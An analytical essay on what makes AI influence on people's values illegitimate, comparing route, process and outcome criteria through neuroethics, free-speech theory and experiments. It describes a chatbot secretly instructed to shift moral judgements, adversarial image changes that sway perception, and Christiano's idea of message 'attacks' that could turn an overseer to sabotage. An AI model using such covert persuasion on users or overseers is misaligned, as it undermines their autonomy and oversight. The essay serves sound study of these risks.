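# Whether the channel, the process or the outcome makes AI influence on human values illegitimate

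## The question and the three criteria

AI systems affect what people value as well as what they believe. Some of that influence seems wrong even when the result looks harmless, and philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers give different accounts of why. In her 2023 essays *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, the researcher Nora Ammann illustrates the puzzle with three people who all come to love jazz.

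Daniel is bored by jazz at first and sleeps through parts of a concert he attends with a jazz-loving friend. But he senses that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and eventually he loves the music much as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive psychological techniques and psychoactive substances to convert its members. Finley watches videos on a site whose recommender system, the software that picks what each visitor sees, keeps offering clips about the joys of jazz. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed with jazz, going to concerts and reading books about it.

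The love of jazz is harmless and the same in all three cases, so it can't explain why Elsa's case looks so much worse than Daniel's. Elsa also ended up in a cult, which most people would call a worse result, but if we compare only the love of jazz, the difference has to lie in how the change came about. Ammann places Finley somewhere in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to appreciate jazz either, and the company behind the recommender had commercial reasons to keep showing the videos.

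### Why a ban on influence is no answer

People's values change anyway, and much of what changes them is welcome. The simplest rule would forbid AI systems to influence anyone's values, but the same rule applied to people would condemn Daniel's friend.

Ammann's essay *1. Premise one* (2023) argues that values have to be able to change. People have limited minds, and the world is too large for them to have attitudes about everything in advance. Sooner or later they meet something on which they have no settled view, and forming one adds to or alters what they care about. Often the change is a refinement, as when someone who took honesty to mean never knowingly saying false things comes to think that it also rules out misleading people with true ones. Ammann also draws on L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which change people in ways they could not fully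 have foreseen. Another source is Agnes Callard's work on aspiration, the deliberate effort to come to value something one can't yet properly appreciate, which is more or less what Daniel does.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews surveys in which values differ between generations and vary with economic security and the stability of institutions. It also cites research on how values differ over a person's life, in which adolescents give more weight to novelty and social approval, and older adults to emotionally meaningful relationships.

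Ammann grants that some values lie deeper than others and change less often. One might still object that the deepest values never change, and that someone who learns to love poetry has merely found a new source of pleasure, which was the real value all along. That claim is hard to test, and it wouldn't settle much, because Elsa would have the same complaint against the cult even if her love of jazz turned out to be only a means to pleasure.

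A value change is a *lasting* change in what a person cares about, as distinct from a change in what they believe or do on one occasion. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) shows why the definition requires the change to last. In its experiment, 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, under a prompt that named no values and told the model to recommend nothing. The others read a fixed text of AI-generated considerations. Straight afterwards, the people who had chatted gave more weight than the readers to personal concerns, such as their own success, relative to social ones. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, but it had nearly disappeared by the next task, which everyone did without AI. The shift was too brief to count as a value change, though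 it might have affected a decision made in those few minutes.

The experiment also shows how hard it would be to build an assistant with no influence, since this one had instructions not to push. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) claims more generally that most systems trained and deployed among people will affect people's preferences, whether or not anyone intends it. A milder rule might let AI systems influence people only by rational persuasion, that is, with reasons and evidence. Even that is stricter than the standard people hold each other to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), few would accept that rational persuasion is the only legitimate form of influence.

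### Legitimacy as a procedural notion

Ammann takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy and uses it to describe how a change came about, not how good the change is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes Philip Pettit's version of this distinction. For Pettit, a state is just if the social order it imposes promotes freedom from domination for all its citizens, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. A state can be one without the other. Likewise, influence on a person's values is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whether or not its result is good. For example, a friend who talks someone into a bad cause openly and with honest arguments has influenced them legitimately.

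Ammann asks about procedure because a value change also changes the standard by which the person would judge it. The bored Daniel and the jazz-loving Daniel might judge those weeks of listening quite differently, and it isn't obvious whose judgment to use.

Asking whether the person accepts the influence doesn't help either. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean people's belief in an authority, but by that measure Elsa's cult is legitimate for as long as she believes in it.

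Even if legitimacy is procedural, a procedure can still be judged by its results. Among political philosophers, instrumentalists hold that only the quality of the outcomes makes a procedure acceptable, pure proceduralists hold that only the procedure itself counts, and many combine the two views. The same positions are available for influence on values. Someone can hold that a way of changing people is acceptable exactly when it leads to results that are good or that those people would endorse.

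*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a short workshop version of Ammann's argument, concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. For example, a music service that played Daniel only what he already liked might have kept him from jazz for good.

### The three criteria

Under the *channel criterion*, influence is illegitimate because of the route it takes into the mind or the amount of information it carries. Under the *process criterion*, influence is illegitimate when it changes a person without engaging their capacity to respond to reasons. Under the *outcome criterion*, influence is illegitimate when its results are bad or the person influenced would reject them.

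"Channel" covers two separate things. One is the route, the physical way an influence reaches the mind, either through the senses or by direct action on the brain. In the chapter *Why Means Matter*, the legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz uses this distinction to propose that the law should prohibit direct interventions without consent, with few exceptions, and presume that influence through the senses is permissible, especially when it is an exercise of free speech.

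Bandwidth measures, in bits, how many different messages the sender could have sent. A sender who picks one message out of *N* equally likely ones sends log₂ *N* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit and the choice of one video from a million carries about 20. A message's route does not determine its bandwidth. Switching an electrode on or off sends one bit by acting directly on the brain, while a long novel delivers many bits through the eyes. The worry about bandwidth is that a sender with more messages to choose from has a better chance of finding one that works on a particular reader.

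In *Protecting Minds* (2026), the philosopher Thomas Douglas defends a version of the process criterion. He argues for a right against mental interference, which protects people against some actions that alter their mental states through processes that aren't sensitive to the reasons for or against the alteration. A mental process is reasons-sensitive if its result would have differed had the relevant reasons differed. Daniel would presumably have stayed bored by jazz if it had nothing to offer an attentive listener, but the cult could have taught Elsa to venerate something as meaningless as a dial tone. Ammann's own test, how far the person steered the change and could have stopped it, is similar.

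The outcome criterion needs a standard for judging results, which could be either a general account of what is good or bad for people or the person's own verdict. The second is complicated because people have views about what they want now and also about how they want to change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call the latter "preference-change preferences", and distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from outright manipulation.

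### Where the criteria disagree

The channel and process criteria can disagree, as they do about loot boxes, which are computer game purchases that yield a random prize. Loot boxes reach the player through the eyes and ears, as speech does, so they are unobjectionable by the channel criterion. But Douglas counts them as a form of conditioning that can infringe the right against mental interference, and says the same of subliminal images.

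*Channel against outcome.* *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a real counterpart to the jazz cases. The patient, Mr. B., had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years when surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward. His symptoms fell from extremely severe to mild. About half a year after the operation, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved, and from then on he listened almost exclusively to Johnny Cash. The songs made him feel good and never annoyed him. When the stimulators ran down, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites, including the Rolling Stones.

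This influence is suspect if we judge it by its route alone, but it is hard to see what is wrong with its result. The case involves only one patient, though, and it isn't a clean example. Bublitz's rule against nonconsensual interventions may not apply, because Mr. B. had consented to the treatment, but he did so to treat his disorder, and nobody had planned the new taste. It is also debatable whether a taste that disappears when the battery runs down is a lasting change.

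*Process against outcome.* *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) roughly reverses Ammann's thought experiment by keeping the method fixed and varying the result. Fifty-three people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to shift their judgement. The chatbot argued for leniency if the person's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Each person also had four other conversations with a neutral chatbot as a control. When the chatbot pushed for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. When it pushed for leniency, the average fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later.

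Under the process criterion, the two pushes must get the same verdict unless their arguments differed in some way that matters, but under the outcome criterion they can get different verdicts. If people had been too lenient on the acts they first rated low, a push towards strictness improved their judgement, and a push towards leniency on the same acts would have made it worse.

The size of the effect may be overstated, because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people answer a second time. The control ratings are a weak check on this drift because they averaged near the middle, where it would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. Participants rated both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants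 didn't notice the attempt at persuasion, but that evidence is indirect at best.

Few writers rely on a single criterion throughout. In a 2025 UOC interview, *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*, Bublitz still wants a default ban on nonconsensual interventions in the brain. But he also says it matters how much control and awareness people have, whether an intervention bypasses rational thinking, and what it aims at.

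### The systems, and what a training rule needs

A recommender system records what each user clicks on or watches, predicts what will hold that user's attention, shows the items with the highest predictions and learns from the response. Designers give such a system a *reward*, a number, such as minutes watched, that training pushes it to increase. Kanwal and Tran mention YouTube recommendations turning a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend, a faster version of Finley's story, but they offer this as an illustration and have no measurements.

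An AI assistant is a program such as ChatGPT that answers questions and carries out requests in conversation. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. People increasingly ask AI assistants questions about health, money and everyday decisions that they might once have asked a trusted person.

Developers shape assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The assistant writes several answers to the same request, and a person, the *rater*, picks the best one. The developers use many of these choices to train a separate scoring model to predict what raters will prefer. Its prediction is the reward, and the developers adjust the assistant so that its answers get a higher reward. Some raters are paid, while others are ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button.

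Recommenders learn from what people do, and RLHF learns from what people say they prefer. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argues that both change the preferences they track, because the system treats people according to what it has learned, which changes their behaviour and, in turn, what they want. The proposal also criticises the EU's AI law for focusing on behaviour, since a system that changes people's preferences without immediately changing their behaviour could escape regulation. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) adds that a system that satisfies preferences it created is shaping people when it appears to serve them, and that the power of newer AI agents to do this is still poorly understood.

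A criterion can be correct and still be useless for training. A *trainable rule* is one that developers can turn into labels, penalties or written instructions. Training scores what a system does, so the rule has to identify something a person or program can observe and determine its score. "Respect the user's autonomy" does neither until someone specifies what to look for.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real-world use of language models can disempower people, gives labellers written rules for deciding when a user has wrongly taken on an AI's values. The rules exclude genuine moral learning, even if the user's position changed, provided that the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result authentically represents their own values. They also exclude confusion about values that came from somewhere else, such as friends, therapy or a religious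 community. Labellers can apply these rules to a transcript, but their only evidence about the user is what the user typed, and Elsa, after enough time in the cult, might type that jazz authentically represents her values.

This leaves the problem of checking the labels. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that when a real task is too hard for people to evaluate directly, there is often no ground truth to compare a judgement with. Judging whether influence is legitimate looks like such a task. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* also warns that a measurable proxy can diverge from what it stands for once a system optimises it.

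Influence is harder to judge by its outcome because the outcome can depend on when it is measured. Teng and colleagues found that the judgements a chatbot had shifted had not moved back after two weeks, while the shift that Rahman and colleagues measured was gone by the next task. A score computed at the end of the conversation would have recorded a change in both studies without showing which one would last.

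## Speech compared with direct intervention in the brain

The route an influence takes is easier to check than the process it sets off or the outcome it produces, because observers can usually tell whether something reached a person through the eyes or through an electrode without guessing at that person's state of mind. Many people also feel that the route matters. Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement*, asked 293 Americans to read about a 13-year-old who bullies another student and is then offered moral enhancement, an intervention meant to make someone morally better. Readers were significantly more troubled when the intervention was a drug. Buller (2025), in *Mental Integrity, Neurotechnology, and Extended Mind Thesis*, traces the alarm about such technologies to a belief that direct brain interventions threaten rational autonomy in a way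 that other kinds of manipulation and persuasion don't.

Bublitz and another legal scholar, Reinhard Merkel, have tried to support this feeling with an argument. The philosopher Neil Levy thinks the feeling is mistaken.

### The argument from control

In their 2014 article "Crimes Against Minds", Bublitz and Merkel proposed a legal right to mental self-determination. The right would protect people against manipulation and severe interference with their minds, by the state or anyone else. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right*, compare such proposed rights to the right to bodily integrity, which lies behind the rule that doctors need a patient's consent.

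Such a right needs some way to distinguish interference from the influence people have on each other's minds all the time. Bublitz and Merkel rely on the difference between direct and indirect interventions, but those words are easy to misread. In a comment on *Moral Enhancement* by Focquaert and Schermer (2015), Bublitz points out that talk therapy changes the brain as surely as a drug does, so the distinction can't be between changing brains and changing minds. It can't be about the length of the causal chain either. He compares watching psychedelic patterns on a large screen with swallowing a pill that produces the same visions. People call the pill direct, even though the body has to digest it and carry the drug from the blood into the brain, while the patterns set off brain activity as soon as the light hits the retina.

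Bublitz therefore draws the line by route alone: whatever a person perceives through the outward senses is indirect, and everything else is direct. There are no degrees of directness under this definition, and it doesn't assume that mind and brain are separate things. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a right to mental self-determination, and control over their own minds is a central part of it.
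2. When an influence arrives through the senses, people have some control over its effects and can resist it.
3. Direct interventions regularly bypass that control and resistance.
4. So direct interventions without consent usually violate the right, and influence through the senses usually doesn't.

Premises 2 and 3 are claims about psychology, and most of the argument depends on them. Both are quite plausible. A person can look away from an advertisement, doubt it or ask a friend about it, but can't resist a magnetic field applied to the brain in any of these ways. Bublitz admits that people don't fully control how they react to a heartbreaking story about refugees, and that they have less control over stimuli that never reach awareness. But he suggests that even then, the mind as a whole has more control over the stimuli that evolution shaped it to process than over an electric current.

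The suggestion that evolution equipped people to control their responses to what they perceive is weak. Evolution presumably shaped the way people startle at a sudden bang, and they have almost no control over it. A designer can also exploit people's responses to faces or to random rewards, as the makers of loot boxes do. Bublitz accepts that his claims about control are empirical and may have exceptions. In *Why Means Matter* he adds that direct interventions misappropriate mechanisms of the brain, but a skilled flatterer arguably does that too.

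### The listener's own judgement

Free-speech theory offers another reason to treat words differently from electrodes. What someone says has little effect until the listener accepts it. T. M. Scanlon developed this idea in *A theory of freedom of expression* (1972), and *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy* (Godfrey-Smith, 2026) reconstructs his argument. Scanlon holds that a state may have only those powers that citizens could grant it while still regarding themselves as autonomous and rational. Autonomous people see themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe and in weighing reasons for action. They know they will sometimes make mistakes, but they wouldn't let the government prevent those mistakes by controlling what other people may say to them.

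Scanlon concluded that two kinds of harm can never help to justify a legal restriction on speech. One is the harm of coming to believe something false. The other is the harm that results when speech contributes to a harmful act merely by leading someone to think it worth performing. The state can punish the act, but the speaker only offered a reason, and the listener judged it good enough. Scanlon would let the state suppress a recipe for home-made nerve gas, because a recipe supplies the means to do harm, whereas an argument for using nerve gas can lead to harm only by convincing someone.

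When a friend praises jazz to Daniel, the effect depends on how he judges the praise. An electrode that made him love jazz would give him nothing to judge until the change had happened.

This doesn't show that influence through speech is legitimate, though. Scanlon's principle limits what governments may do, and speakers can wrong their listeners in ways that no government should punish. Scanlon abandoned much of the theory within a decade, and in *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech* he calls it mistaken in important respects. He worried, among other things, that it would rule out laws against deceptive advertising. A customer who believes a false advertisement does exercise judgement, but relies on evidence that the seller has falsified.

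Godfrey-Smith defends a lighter version of Scanlon's view that drops its Kantian account of agency and applies to institutions and social norms as well as to states. He thinks many forms of expression deserve protection because making up one's own mind has a special status. He holds commercial speech to a higher standard of honesty because its incentives are different. He also thinks dishonesty undermines the kind of discussion that makes speech worth protecting, so he would accept government restrictions on deliberate disinformation if there were a reliable way to detect insincerity. In practice, he thinks such restrictions would be a bad idea.

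If that is right, legitimacy depends on whether people get to make up their own minds, and the senses are only the usual way of giving them something to think about. The argument may also be a weaker defence of AI products than of Daniel's friend. Companies run most recommender systems and assistants for profit, and Godfrey-Smith is inclined to widen his commercial exception beyond advertising, though he isn't sure how far.

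### Levy's parity principle

Levy's parity principle holds that we should treat internal and external interventions alike unless someone can identify an ethically relevant difference between them. Heinrichs (2017) examines Levy's strong and weak versions of the principle in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*.

The strong version rests on the extended-mind thesis, the claim that a person's mental states can extend beyond the skull. The usual example is Otto, an imaginary man with a failing memory who uses a notebook to look up things that other people would remember. If the notebook is literally part of Otto's mind, then altering it is ethically on a par with altering his brain, other things being equal. In *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, Levy concludes that interventions in the brain aren't especially problematic just because they are internal.

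Heinrichs replies that this follows only if we also assume that everything that contributes to how a mind works has the same moral value. Otto's notebook could be part of his mind and still deserve less protection than his brain. Heinrichs asks whether covering up the paper on which someone is doing sums is really on a par with using magnetic stimulation to disable the part of the brain that is doing them. Anyone who hesitates over that example has a reason to doubt the assumption, whatever they think about where minds end.

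The weak version doesn't depend on the extended mind. It holds that changes to a person's surroundings are on a par with changes to the brain exactly to the extent that our reasons for objecting to changes to the brain also apply to changes to the surroundings. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. Bublitz could accept it and answer that the reason for objecting to changes to the brain is loss of control, which applies to electrodes but mostly not to speech.

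Replying to Bublitz and Merkel, Levy argues that an intervention that works through a person's psychology can be just as destructive of control as a direct one, and that some direct interventions are morally unproblematic. He adds that indirect interventions threaten autonomy far more often and more deeply than direct ones, now and for the foreseeable future. He concludes that the distinction between direct and indirect interventions isn't even a useful heuristic.

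That conclusion goes too far. Nearly all influence comes through the senses, so nearly all wrongful influence would too, even if only one remark in a million were wrongful. To know whether the route is a useful warning sign, we would have to compare the *proportion* of wrongful cases among sensory influences with the proportion among direct brain interventions. A brain intervention carried out without consent is surely more likely to wrong someone than a typical remark is. Levy's point about frequency is a good reason to spend more effort on threats that come through the senses, but it doesn't show that the route is useless as a warning sign.

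### Passive and active interventions

Focquaert and Schermer start from the parity principle and try to supply the ethically relevant difference it requires. They think the route matters only insofar as it indicates whether people take part in changing themselves. An *active* intervention needs the person's psychological or behavioural effort to work, while a *passive* one works by itself. Cognitive behavioural therapy is highly active because patients have to practise new ways of thinking from day to day. Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's tremor is highly passive because the device stops the tremor without effort from the patient. Neurofeedback, in which people learn to regulate their brain activity while watching it on a display, falls in between.

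Focquaert and Schermer worry mainly that passive interventions may deprive people of the chance to object. Someone in therapy for anger might notice that she is also becoming less spontaneous, decide that she doesn't like it and stop cooperating. With a passive intervention, the change may come too abruptly for that, or she may not notice it at all. They describe a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became manic after deep brain stimulation. He bought several houses and a few cars, and spent huge sums on clothes and parties. While the stimulator was on, it impaired the judgement he would have needed to object to the treatment, and he denied that anything about him had changed. When it was off, he admitted the impairment, but his motor symptoms came back.

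Bublitz doubts that effort is the right criterion. Watching a film about refugees takes hardly any effort but may change a viewer's opinions about immigration, while someone on LSD may work hard at examining their altered perceptions. He prefers the criterion of control, which a person can have without effort. Patients who set their own stimulators are passive in Focquaert and Schermer's sense, but he doesn't think this undermines their autonomy. For him, the problem arises when someone else controls the stimulator without the patient's consent.

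The philosopher Simon Gaus raises a different difficulty in a comment published with Focquaert and Schermer's reply. He argues that people can take an active part in an intervention without knowing it is meant to change them, and then taking part gives them no real power to refuse. But if an intervention counts as active only when people know that someone is trying to change them, most moral education is passive, because role models and stories tend to work best when nobody announces their purpose. Focquaert and Schermer accept that active interventions require awareness, but deny that effective moral education is passive, since nobody learns to reason morally without paying attention. Their reply seems right about moral reasoning, but it is less convincing about the values that children absorb from the adults around them.

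Finley's love of jazz raises the same problem. Finley put in plenty of effort, but may never have realised that a recommender was steering the process. The change was active if effort is enough, but passive if awareness is also necessary. Requiring awareness would also make much of an ordinary upbringing passive.

Gaus also questions whether gradual change is safer. Someone who agrees to a whole treatment in advance decides before it has altered them. When change comes in stages, the earlier stages partly shape each later decision. When Finley clicks on the twentieth jazz video, the first nineteen have already influenced that choice.

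### Nudges and a drug in the air

A nudge steers people's choices by arranging the situation in which they choose, for instance by putting salads at the front of a cafeteria. Critics object that nudges fail to treat people as rational agents. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt replies that nudges needn't exploit irrational processes or make anyone less rational, and Levy argues that they can give people reasons. Douglas (2022) argues in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* that if these defences succeed, they also apply to some brain interventions carried out without consent.

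In a companion article, *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too* (2022), Douglas imagines cafeteria staff spraying a safe drug into the air that, when inhaled, gives customers a mild desire for certain flavours common in vegetables. Most people would think this wrong. But a popular defence of the salad display is that it merely replaces one influence on people's choices with a similar one, and Douglas argues that if this makes the display innocuous, it makes the spray innocuous too. Someone who finds the spray unacceptable has to give up that defence or find a relevant difference between the two cases. Douglas considers two objections to his argument and rejects both.

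Levy's *Nudges in a post-truth world* defends "nudges to reason", which make people more responsive to genuine evidence, for example by presenting it through a source that won't provoke them into rejecting it. If these nudges are legitimate because they make people more responsive to evidence, then a drug that made people better at weighing evidence would seem to be legitimate too.

We can test whether the route itself matters by changing Douglas's example. Suppose the drug has no smell, and a rival cafeteria creates the same mild desire with the scent of roasting vegetables. The drug is a direct intervention and the scent an indirect one. The scent seems less objectionable, but one obvious explanation is that customers can smell it, work out what the staff are doing and discount their sudden appetite. If the staff diluted the scent until nobody consciously noticed it, it would lose most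 of that advantage, even though it would still be an indirect intervention.

### Legitimate implants and illegitimate words

Some direct interventions are legitimate, such as the brain stimulation that Mr. B. agreed to for his disorder. Kiener and Douglas, in *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, argue that implants can even increase a person's autonomy. Their imaginary patient Maria has an implant that predicts epileptic seizures and prevents them with electrical pulses. An app notifies her of each pulse and lets her veto it, and as her anxiety fades she judges her situation more accurately. Kiener and Douglas also quote a real patient with a similar implant, who said, "I felt more in control when I used the device."

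Another of their invented patients, Alex, has an implant that gives him an urge to rest whenever studying might bring on a seizure. The urge is hard to resist, but it frees him from seizures that would restrict his life far more. If some of these interventions protect him only because he can't easily ignore them, being able to resist them would make him less autonomous overall, even though that ability counts as a safeguard in Bublitz and Merkel's argument.

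*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement When We Could have a Socrates?* argues that biomedical changes to people's moral emotions bypass their reasoning, and so deny them a say in who they become, even when they consent. But as Schermer and Focquaert point out in their reply to the legal scholar Elizabeth Shaw, people can have good moral reasons for wanting more empathy or self-control and still need practice, or perhaps a more passive intervention, to get it. Someone who chooses a treatment for those reasons has used their reasoning, even if the treatment itself bypasses it.

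Consent has limits. Kiener and Douglas also imagine Robert, who has bipolar disorder and chooses an implant that steadies his emotions. When he considers a stressful job far from his family and therapist, the implant dampens the anxiety that would have warned him against it. He takes the job and suffers as a result. The manic Parkinson's patient shows that such problems also occur in real life. Focquaert and Schermer therefore want doctors to warn patients that other people may notice changes in them before they do, and to offer counselling before and after the operation.

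This refutes the simpler view that acting directly on the brain makes an influence illegitimate. It doesn't refute Bublitz, who proposes to ban only direct interventions without consent, but it does mean that his rule needs consent to separate the acceptable cases from the rest.

Influence through the senses can also be clearly illegitimate. Shaw gives the examples of using subliminal messages or hypnosis without consent to make a person less impulsive. In another of her cases, someone tricks a weak-willed person into believing that she has taken a pill for self-control, and the belief itself makes her behave better. Schermer and Focquaert agree that subliminal suggestion is completely passive. Indoctrination is more serious because it can reshape a person's whole outlook. Elsa's cult would hardly have been legitimate even if it had relied on isolation, repetition and fear without the drugs.

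Shaw uses an example about hormones to explain why intention matters. A natural fall in a woman's hormone levels might make risks less attractive to her, but this wouldn't necessarily undermine her autonomy, even though she never agreed to it. If someone secretly lowered the same hormones to manipulate her, he would fail to respect her as an autonomous agent. The chemistry is the same in both cases, so Shaw asks instead whether an influence changes people by giving them good reasons to change. This question applies to conversations as much as to drugs.

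### The route as evidence and as a precaution

The route may still be useful as evidence of whether an influence is legitimate. Direct interventions are more likely than speech to work abruptly, go unnoticed or leave no room for refusal, so if all we know about an influence is that it came through an electrode, we have some reason for suspicion. But knowing the route adds very little once we also know, for example, that the patient understood the risks, can switch the device off and still endorses the result when it is off.

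Treating speech more leniently than direct intervention also makes sense as a legal precaution. A ban on direct interventions without consent would barely restrict most people, because they rarely have a good reason to drug or stimulate one another without asking, and the law could make exceptions for cases such as emergency treatment. A ban on speaking to people without their consent would make ordinary life impossible and give whoever enforced it the power over opinion that Scanlon wanted to deny to governments. So the law can reasonably presume that speech is permissible, even if a fair amount of it is manipulative.

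Such a precaution might one day matter for AI systems that act on the brain. Kiener and Douglas suggest that AI could run an implant like Robert's, recognising the user's emotions from neural activity and deciding when to adjust them. But recommender systems and AI assistants reach people by the same route, through screens and speakers, whether they inform or manipulate them. A rule based only on the route would have to permit both Teng and colleagues' persuasive chatbot and their neutral one, or forbid both.

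## Limits on how much a system can say

Some of these systems do differ in bandwidth, the other half of the channel criterion. A warning light and an AI assistant both reach people through the eyes, but the light is either on or off, so it carries 1 bit at a time, while the assistant carries far more.

The more messages a sender can choose from, the more likely it is that at least one would work. Suppose that one message in a billion, scattered at random, would make a particular man abandon a cause he has good reason to support. If the sender has 100 million possible messages, there is about a 10% chance that at least one would work. With 10 billion, the chance is over 99.99%. The sender still has to find the right message, by trial and error or with a good model of the man, so bandwidth sets only an upper limit on what a sender can do.

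### The low-bandwidth overseer

In *Universality and security amplification*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied this idea in the late 2010s to a plan for training AI systems. Under the plan, a person called the overseer answers hard questions by splitting them into easier ones, which go to assistants trained to answer as the overseer would. The danger is an attack, Christiano's term for a sequence of messages that makes someone stop cooperating honestly. For example, a clever argument might convince the overseer to sabotage the project. Adding more copies of the overseer doesn't help, because the same argument would convince them all.

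His remedy was to let each copy see only questions too simple to contain an attack. If the original question is whether some event helped cause the Great Depression, one copy might only have to say when the event happened. This arrangement became known as a low-bandwidth overseer.

To define "simple", Christiano imagines picking a question at random. If µ(Q) is the probability that he picks question Q, the complexity of Q is −log µ(Q). In base 2, a question he would pick once in 100 million tries has a complexity of about 27 bits. Half the time, he picks a question and then replaces it with one of its subquestions. Many questions about history lead to "When did it happen?", so that subquestion can be more probable than any one of them, and therefore simpler. If a question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion is sure to be simpler only if it leaves out about 5 bits of information about the original.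 Christiano didn't think this definition was right as it stood.

He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ such questions wouldn't include an attack on a careful, well-briefed researcher. He felt fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, and didn't know where in between the attacks would start. If we treat these numbers as counts of the different messages a person might receive, they come to about 27 and 100 bits.

Ordinary English is so predictable that each word carries only about 2.6 bits on a low estimate, so 27 bits is about 10 words and 100 bits is about 38. At that rate, an assistant's 300-word reply carries about 790 bits. A sender who could use any sequence of words from a 10,000-word vocabulary, grammatical or not, would convey 13.3 bits per word and pass 100 bits with the eighth word.

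Part of the appeal of 10⁸ is that people could check it. Christiano estimated that someone who wrote a question every 30 seconds, full time, would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce 2 million. He suspected that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. At those rates, ten people could match 100 million random tries in roughly three weeks to five years. Matching 10³⁰ would take them more than 10²⁰ years.

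These numbers were guesses, and nobody seems to have tested them since or trained a system under such a limit. Assistants now write replies of any length, and the raters who help train them compare whole answers.

### How small choices add up

Each time a recommender system picks one of a million videos, the choice carries about 20 bits. Each further pick multiplies the number of possible sequences by a million and so adds about 20 bits. Five picks allow 10³⁰ sequences, the number that worried Christiano, and fifty picks carry about 1,000 bits. These figures count only the recommender's selection, since other people made the videos.

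Christiano's scheme largely avoids this problem. Each small question can go to a copy of the overseer who has seen none of the other questions, and in principle a table of recorded answers could replace the overseer. But Finley remembers the earlier jazz videos when the next one starts, so a limit on each message would do little to protect Finley without a limit on the total. An assistant with a total allowance of 100 bits would use it up in 38 words.

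### Pictures that shift judgements

Pictures have very high bandwidth, so they are a good place to look for influence that people can't assess. Tiny changes to a picture's pixels can make a neural network classify a bear as a truck, while a person would see only a bear with slight noise. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether such changes also affect people.

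In one experiment, 389 people viewed two copies of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. A program had altered one copy to make neural networks rate it as more like a cat, for example, and the other to make them rate it as more like a truck. The original photograph showed neither. When asked which copy looked more like a cat, people tended to choose the one altered towards cat, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 256. At that setting, they chose the intended copy 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that hadn't been used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time.

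People's answers changed with the question, so they can't simply have been picking the more distorted copy. This helps answer the doubts raised by *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, which found that agreement between people and neural networks on adversarial images fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for details such as the answer choices.

The effect was small for the bandwidth involved. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, and the program could change each one by −2 to +2 steps. That gave it about 456,000 bits, more than 500 times as many as a 300-word reply carries, and it moved people's choices by 2 percentage points.

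In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) produced a much larger effect. They showed people altered photographs of animals for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. They designed the changes with a neural network trained to resist such changes, which made its remaining weaknesses more like those of human vision. About 90% of the answers no longer named the original animal. When they aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

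These changes were larger than the 2-step ones, though still small compared with the difference between two ordinary photographs. But changes of the same size had almost no effect on people when they were designed with an ordinary network. The number of possible pictures was the same in both cases, so the effect depended on how well the network used to design them matched human vision.

The most precise example comes from monkeys. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from small groups of sites in the monkeys' visual cortex, fitted a model to the recordings overnight and used it to make nearly invisible changes to new pictures. In one experiment with seven sites, the altered pictures drove a chosen site well beyond its normal range of activity while the other six mostly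 stayed close to normal. At one of these sites, ordinary pictures produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, and the altered ones produced an average of 514.

Under Bublitz's definition this is an indirect intervention, because the monkeys only looked at pictures, yet it acts on chosen parts of the brain much as an electrode is meant to. A rule that presumes influence through the senses is harmless would allow it. But the researchers needed electrodes in the monkeys' brains to build the model, so nobody could yet do this to a stranger through a phone.

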